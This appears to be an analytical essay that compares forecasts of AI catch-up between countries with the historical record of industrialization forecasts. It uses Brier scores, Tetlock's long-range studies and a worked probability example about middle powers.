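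Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from Epoch's estimate of three months in October 2025. The score gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the memo meant that open models would catch up with the frontier, it was wrong for at least three years. It was closer to right about price, since K3 cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and ranked above it on Arena's general text leaderboard.

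The memo also assumed that companies would keep publishing strong models, but a company that has spent several billion dollars on one might prefer to sell access to it. Much of the supply of open models now depends on a few Chinese companies. They could decide to stop publishing, or their government could tell them to.

In October 2025, *State of AI*, a yearly review of the field, predicted that a Chinese developer would overtake the Americans on a major ranking within twelve months, and named Arena's and Artificial Analysis's as examples. The Chinese model K3 came first on Arena's web-design ranking but only third on Artificial Analysis's index, so the prediction came true only if a ranking for a single skill counts. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* uses a stricter test, which is whether a Chinese model can reach first place and hold it long enough to change people's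 perceptions. The prediction failed by that test, since K3 fell from third to ninth in two months.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The forecasts above assume that researchers work at about the same speed everywhere. Some people expect AI systems to do more and more of the research, which would most help the company that already has the best system. In the extreme version of this forecast, that company improves so quickly that nobody can catch up.

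Suppose, as an invented example, that a leading company is seven months ahead and that research goes twice as fast for any company with a model above a certain level. The leader reaches that level in January and the follower in August. Between those dates, the leader makes progress that would have taken 14 months at the old speed, while the follower makes seven months' worth. The gap in ability has doubled by August, but the follower now also works at double speed. It therefore needs only seven months to reach the point where the leader was in August, which means it is still seven months behind.

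The leader's lead in time would also grow if it had far more compute to run its AI researchers on, or if it kept its best model to itself so others couldn't use or distill it. A leader might also use its temporary advantage to stop a rival from continuing, for example by hacking the rival's computers. A lag of a few months could then decide the outcome.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the best-known dated forecast of this kind, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In their scenario, an American company uses its own AI agents to speed up its research, its Chinese rival trails by some months, and Chinese spies steal one of its models early in 2027. It is too early to judge the forecast because its decisive events all fall in 2027 or later. Up to the summer of 2026, Chinese developers were not falling steadily further behind. Analysts now expect a longer lag,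 but the new restrictions are an obvious explanation, so it is weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

### Using AI on other people's terms

Most countries have no frontier developer and little compute, so they can only buy access. Lee predicted in 2017 that they would have to negotiate with whichever country supplied most of their AI software, letting its companies profit from their users in return for welfare payments, and would "essentially become that country's economic dependent". This is close to dependency theory, with software in place of foreign-owned factories. He gave no date, and no country has yet struck such a bargain. In 2018 he also forecast that AI would replace outsourced factory and call-centre jobs in poorer countries within ten years. If he is right, the next latecomers would lose the route that South Korea and Taiwan took to industrialize.

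American developers and the US government already limit access to some advanced AI models. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, argues in remarks reprinted in *Famous quotes* (2026) that American developers are moving towards choosing their customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Middle powers, countries with some wealth and influence but no frontier developer, would then suffer the disruption from AI without necessarily sharing the benefits. The US government has also imposed temporary controls on Anthropic's models, and it initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. India's programme with OpenAI aims to build "sovereign" capabilities, but the supplier is American.

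The case for middle powers rests partly on open-weight models, because no supplier can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded. Many countries could get the hardware for one copy. K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 trillion bytes at half a byte each, or roughly the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. But serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, and an older model falls further behind the frontier every month. A country that accepts being four months behind can have much of what the leaders have, as long as someone keeps publishing new open-weight models.

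Some middle powers also control things that the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes the chips, and two of the three main producers of the fast memory built into them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The American controls depended on these countries' cooperation, since the Netherlands and Japan had to agree in 2023 to restrict their own sales of chip-making equipment to China. So far, these countries have mostly used their position to support American policy rather than to bargain for access to American models. They could ask for guaranteed access in return, but one supplier would have little success if the others kept selling without conditions.

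## How much the older record should change our confidence

Experts dismissed South Korea's prospects around 1960, and people remember that forecast because the country became rich. They usually cite it in reply to anyone who predicts that a country cannot catch up in AI. Nobody quotes a 1960 forecast that the Central African Republic would still be poor in 2026, though it would have been right.

Easterly found the same bias among economists. He searched an index of economics journals for articles published between 1969 and the early 1990s, and found 717 on Singapore and one on the Central African Republic, which had a similar population. He warned against copying every habit of successful countries, since some of those habits may not have contributed to their success.

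Luck alone would make some countries seem to succeed repeatedly. Easterly simulated 120 imaginary countries in which lasting differences accounted for a third of the variation in growth and luck for the rest. In 12 of 50 runs, four or more countries were in the fastest-growing tenth in two periods in a row, as Botswana, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were in reality.

The famous forecasts are mostly the ones that went wrong, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of how often forecasters are wrong. Counting every country in a group, including those that did what pessimists expected, gives a fairer estimate.

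### Being right about 87 percent of countries

Of the 101 economies that the World Bank counted as middle-income in 1960, 13 had become high-income by 2008. A forecaster who predicted that none of them would do so would have been right about 88, or 87 percent, without knowing anything about any of them. American economists have a similar record with recessions. Pritchett and Summers believe that the consensus forecast has not predicted a single recession a year ahead since 1950. It was still right in most years, because a recession came only every five or six years on average.

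The Brier score is a better test than the share of correct answers, because it takes account of how sure the forecaster was. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The forecaster who gave every country a zero chance has an error of 1 for each of the 13 successes and no error for the rest, which makes 13 ÷ 101, or 0.129. Someone who gave every country a 13 percent chance scores:

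(13 × 0.87² + 88 × 0.13²) ÷ 101 = 0.112

The table also includes a hypothetical forecaster who knows something about the countries. This forecaster gives 20 of them a 50 percent chance of success, and 10 of those succeed. The other 81 get a 4 percent chance, and three of those succeed.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that no country will succeed | 0.129 | 0.60 |
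| Gives every country 13 percent | 0.112 | 0.38 |
| Knows something about the countries | 0.078 | 0.26 |

The Brier score penalizes certainty surprisingly little, and knowing which countries have better prospects improves it about twice as much as admitting uncertainty does. The logarithmic score penalizes certainty more. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so giving zero chance to something that happens would score infinity. The table uses 1 percent in place of zero.

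The forecaster who gives every country 13 percent also has an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1960 knew that 13 percent was the right figure. Anyone who gave each country more than about a 26 percent chance would have had a worse Brier score than someone who gave them all no chance. Someone impressed by Japan's growth could easily have estimated that high.

### "None of them will"

A pessimist could be right about most middle-income countries individually and still be wrong to claim that none will become rich, since one success would refute that claim. If each country has a 13 percent chance of becoming rich and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 75 percent (1 − 0.87¹⁰). For all 101 economies, the chance that none succeeds is about one in a million.

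But countries' fates are not independent. Nine of the 13 successes were in East Asia (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore) or were Western European countries that joined the European Community between 1973 and 1986 (Ireland, Greece, Spain and Portugal). Suppose that ten neighbouring countries have a 20 percent chance of sharing a regional boom. In a boom each has a 45 percent chance of becoming rich, and otherwise each has a 5 percent chance. The average is still 13 percent, but the results are different:

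| Ten countries with a 13 percent chance each | Independent fates | Shared boom |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | 75% | 52% |
| Four or more succeed | 3% | 15% |

When countries' successes cluster, a prediction that none of them will become rich is safer, because the whole group may fail together. If the prediction is wrong, though, several countries are likely to succeed at once. In this example, news that one country has become rich should raise the estimated chance for each of its neighbours from 13 to about 33 percent, because it suggests a boom is under way.

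Economists disagree about how strongly neighbours affect each other. Easterly cites a study by Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers that found no sign that neighbouring countries grew at similar rates once standard factors were accounted for, and one by Hak Chua that found that a country grows faster when its neighbours invest more. In 1960 a forecaster would also have had to guess which countries to group together, since Asia included Burma as well as the countries that went on to grow quickly.

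### What long-range forecasters have managed

Few people have checked whether experts can make accurate forecasts decades ahead. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked for studies that scored large collections of forecasts made ten or more years in advance. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that he found only a few and that it was hard to learn much from any of them. He then commissioned a new study, which was also hard to learn from.

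Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast held that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Forecasters also seldom recorded how confident they were, and often nobody made a simple forecast of the same thing for comparison. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies went back to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate.

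Most of the forecasts about latecomers lack a probability, an exact date, or both. Rosenstein-Rodan gave figures and a date, so we can compare his list with what happened, but he did not say how likely he thought each figure was. Frank, Myrdal and Kamarck gave neither a probability nor an exact date.

The best evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who began collecting experts' political and economic forecasts in the 1980s. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, found that specialists struggled to beat well-educated people from other fields, or simple extrapolation when forecasting changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. Muehlhauser points out that accuracy fell towards chance by less than he had expected, and that most of the "long-term" forecasts covered only three to five years, although people often cite the book as proof that experts do no better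 than chance after five years.

Tetlock had also asked some of his experts about the next 25 years, and by 2022 he could score the answers. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, looked at two things that change slowly. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that each of 21 possible candidates would openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change. These are the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts:

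| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which change occurred | 12% | 23% |
| Score for "no change" in every case | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Score for giving every case the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Score of forecasters from other fields | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Score of specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The base rate of nuclear success, 12 percent, is almost the same as the share of countries that became rich in the World Bank's count, and predicting "no change" again did slightly worse than the base rate. The human forecasters beat both, even though the base rate comes from results that nobody could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, the specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases where a country went on to test a bomb and 9 percent to the rest. On borders, specialists did no better than other forecasters.

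These results are encouraging but limited. The questions were chosen to give forecasters a fair chance, the sample was small, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The base rate also depends on which countries are counted as candidates, and it would have been far lower with all of the world's roughly 200 countries included.

Tetlock and colleagues also show how a confident "no" can look like skill. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 percent, and the others put it at 13 percent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). Similarly, someone who said in 1955 that no poor country could industrialize would have looked like a good forecaster for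 several years.

Most of the forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the forecast period got longer. If an event has a 20 percent chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays constant, its chance is 36 percent over ten years and 67 percent over twenty-five.

### What carries over to AI

Knowledge spreads in AI as it did in industrialization. Taiwan's state laboratory acquired chip technology from RCA, and AI developers read each other's papers, download each other's models and train on each other's output. Matching an existing steel mill or language model also becomes cheaper over time. The older record is therefore a good reason to doubt any forecast that only two countries will ever be able to build models as good as today's best.

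The older record is a weaker reason to doubt that the leading countries will keep control of advanced AI than to doubt that only they will be able to build it. Factories spread across the Third World in the late twentieth century without closing the income gap with rich countries, and a country that learns to build last year's AI model may gain as little from it.

Governments also respond to forecasts. Prebisch published his to change what governments did, and with AI the response can take only months. The Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) appeared in mid-September. Ten weeks later, after the new American restrictions, Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Forecasting the size of the gap also means forecasting how governments will react to it, so we should be less confident in predictions of either a wide or a narrow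 gap.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI forecasts cover years instead of decades, and forecasting errors grow with time. In Tetlock's data, the specialists' nuclear score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at twenty-five. The short horizon is therefore a reason for more confidence that today's leaders will still lead next year, but a lot can change in one year of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 survey on the longest software tasks that models complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours in April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. For eight-hour tasks, experts gave even odds of success by 2030, people with outstanding forecasting records by 2028, and the public by 2037. By December 2026 the best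 models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so even 2028 may prove too late. Because AI changes this fast, a five-year forecast about it should get no more trust than a forecast about steel several decades ahead.

The short horizon also lets people learn from their mistakes sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey soon after the year ended, whereas Rosenstein-Rodan's forecasts could not be scored for fifteen years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 37 people put the chance of a frontier Chinese model before 2027 at 81 percent (*Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?*). The site resolved the question as yes, for a Brier score of 0.036. By Epoch AI's index, no Chinese model had reached the frontier by the end of 2025, so the yes must depend on a later model or a looser definition of "frontier".

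There are also fewer competitors. If each of three rivals has a 13 percent chance of catching the leader, the chance that at least one does is 34 percent, compared with 75 percent for ten rivals. A small field makes it safer to predict that no rival will catch up, but it also means that one company's or government's decision can overturn the forecast, much as General Park's change of course did in South Korea.

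Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest between three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and by the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A forecast that no Chinese company will take the lead is therefore a claim about dozens of companies, so it is more likely to be wrong than it sounds. But these companies all face the same chip restrictions and would tend to fail together, so the forecast is safer than it would be if their chances were independent.

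Nobody tried to stop South Korea from industrializing. The United States refused to pay for its steel mill but financed most of its imports and bought its exports. The American government is now denying China chips. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because the countries that have them try hard to keep others from getting them. Only three countries openly joined the nuclear powers between 1988 and 2022. One of Tetlock's forecasters said in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them." Denial is a reason to be more confident that few countries will have frontier models, at least while suppliers cooperate. But AI is far more useful in ordinary business than a bomb, so countries have more reason to keep trying. Denial also gives them a reason to make their own chips, and Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese ones.

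A lead in AI might also reinforce itself if the best models speed up the research that produces the next ones. In the older record, countries that could copy often had the advantage. If AI research does speed itself up, forecasts based on that record will underestimate how long the leaders stay ahead. Lee's theory that user data would keep early leaders in front is the only claim of a self-reinforcing lead in AI tested so far, and it has done poorly. The possibility of a self-reinforcing lead should widen the range of forecasts as well as shift them towards concentration.

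The older forecasts were also mostly about whether countries would industrialize, while much of the argument about AI is about who will be first. South Korea became rich without overtaking the United States, and new countries join the group behind the leader much more often than the leader changes. The United States overtook Britain as the largest manufacturer in the late nineteenth century, and China overtook the United States around 2010. Two changes in about 150 years are too few to calculate reliable odds, but they are rare enough that today's leader is the best guess for next year. China was still a middle-income country when it overtook the United States, so a latecomer can take the lead.

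### A procedure, applied to one forecast

The older record is most useful as a way of checking a particular forecast:

1. Decide whether the forecast is about one named country or about every country in a group, and give it a date and a test.
2. Start from how often comparable countries have succeeded.
3. Name the policy change that would remove the barrier, and estimate how likely it is.
4. Widen the range as the date moves further away.

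Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities on its own, though middle powers can keep some independence by working together. The claim has no date, but we can score this version: "By December 2031, no company in a middle power will have trained a model that is within seven months of the best American one on Epoch's index." Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, so a middle power that came this close would match China.

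The calculation needs several assumptions, and none of them is a measurement:

- Ten countries have the money or the engineers to make a serious attempt: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.
- Without a change in policy, each has a 2 percent chance of success in five years. In Tetlock's nuclear sample the five-year rate was 2 percent, and 13 successes among 101 economies in 48 years work out to about 1.4 percent per five years.
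- The policy change is an agreement in which the countries that supply the chip industry bargain together for guaranteed computing power. It has a 15 percent chance of happening in any five years, and it lasts once made.
- After such an agreement, each country's chance is 10 percent per five years.
- Apart from the agreement, the countries' fates are independent.

The central column of the table uses these figures. The other two columns show the results under different assumptions, one set more favourable to the middle powers and one less.

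| Per five years | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance for each country without the agreement | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of the agreement | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Chance for each country with the agreement | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| **Result** | | | |
| A particular country succeeds by 2031 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| At least one succeeds by 2031 | 12% | 25% | 50% |
| At least one succeeds by 2036 | 24% | 46% | 76% |

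On the central assumptions, the Brookings claim has about a 75 percent chance of holding until 2031 and a 54 percent chance of holding until 2036. Someone who was 95 percent sure of it for the next five years should be considerably less sure. But someone who was 95 percent sure that India would fail has no reason to revise that, since the calculation puts the chance of failure at 97 percent. India's chance of success may be lower than the group's average, given how far Sarvam's models trail.

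The probability of at least one success ranges from 12 to 50 percent at five years and from 24 to 76 percent at ten, so the calculation hardly favours either side by 2036. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two co-authors, 2026) deals with this uncertainty by describing four scenarios for middle powers instead of making one prediction. Scenarios are useful for planning, but nobody can score them unless the writer also says how likely each one is.

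Stating the policy change separately makes the forecast easier to revise. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both see an 18 percent chance that North Korea will have the bomb within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20 percent chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90 percent chance of building a bomb. The other thinks it has a 90 percent chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of building one. News that the regime has survived should move the first person to 90 percent and the second only to 20. In the middle-power example, the chance of at least one success by 2031 is about 18 percent if the chip suppliers never reach an agreement and about 65 percent if they reach one right away.
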